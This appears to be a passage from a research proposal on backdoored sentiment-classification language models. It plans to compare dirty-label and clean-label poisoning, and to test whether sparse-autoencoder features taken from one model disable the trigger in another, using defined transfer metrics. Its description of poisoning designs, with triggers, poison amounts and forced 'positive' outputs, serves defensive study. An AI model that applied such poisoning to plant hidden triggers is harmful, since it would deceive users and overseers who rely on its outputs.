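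The researchers would test every combination of these three kinds of content, three triggers, four amounts of poison and five random seeds. This would require 180 fine-tuned models for each language model they study, a little over three times as many as Zeng and colleagues trained in total. They need several amounts of poison because no single amount will give every backdoor the same strength.

The researchers would then measure how far each backdoor moves the logit margin on triggered negative reviews, and compare models with about the same shift. If clean-label models needed three times as much poison to match, the researchers could check whether the amount matters by itself. They could save each model at several points in training and compare dirty-label models that reached the same margin with different amounts of poison.

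The main test is whether features found in one model can disable the backdoor in another. For each model, the researchers would choose a fixed number of features that respond to the trigger, using the same autoencoder and layer throughout. They would then reset those features in a second model to the values a clean model gives them on the same triggered review. If $\Delta_B$ is the backdoor's shift in the margin in model $B$, and $\Delta_{B}'$ is the shift that remains after resetting features chosen in model $A$, the transfer from $A$ to $B$ is

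$$T_{A \to B} = 1 - \frac{\Delta_{B}'}{\Delta_B}$$

A value of 1 means that the borrowed features account for the whole backdoor, and 0 means that resetting them does nothing. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two dirty-label models trained with different seeds, and $C$ and $C'$ two clean-label models. The cost of crossing from one paradigm to the other is then

$$G = \frac{T_{D \to D'} + T_{C \to C'}}{2} - \frac{T_{D \to C} + T_{C \to D}}{2}$$

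For example, if transfer within each paradigm averaged 0.80 and transfer between them averaged 0.75, $G$ would be 0.05. If transfer between them averaged 0.20 instead, $G$ would be 0.60.

Some features would transfer only because every backdoor here makes the model answer "positive". The researchers should repeat the test with features that separate ordinary positive reviews from negative ones, and measure how much of the transfer they explain. As a control, they should also reset random features with similar activity.

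A $G$ near zero would favour the methodological explanation if transfer within each paradigm was high and the controls were low. The two kinds of backdoor would then depend on much the same features, and a defence that removed only one kind would be missing the other for some other reason, such as its search procedure or settings. The methodological explanation would also be supported if $G$ were large for unmatched models but shrank once their margins were equal, because the apparent difference in encoding would have been a difference in strength.

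If $G$ stayed large for all three triggers after matching, that would favour the structural explanation. The lukewarm reviews would help show what the structure depends on. If models trained on them behaved like the clean-label models, it would depend on whether the labels are correct. If they fell in between, encoding would vary gradually with how much the text supports the label, with dirty-label and clean-label backdoors at opposite ends of the range.

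Transfer might also work in only one direction. For example, features from clean-label models might disable dirty-label backdoors, but not the reverse. Clean-label backdoors would then seem to use the dirty-label features plus others, and a defence designed for clean-label backdoors might work against both types. Because $G$ averages the two directions, it would hide this difference, so the researchers should report each direction separately.

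If features failed to transfer even between two dirty-label models with the same trigger, the experiment could not show whether dirty-label and clean-label backdoors work the same way. This could happen, since small networks studied by He and colleagues solved one task with different numbers of hidden units. Researchers would then need to compare something that depends less on individual features, such as the subspace in which each trigger changes the model's activations.
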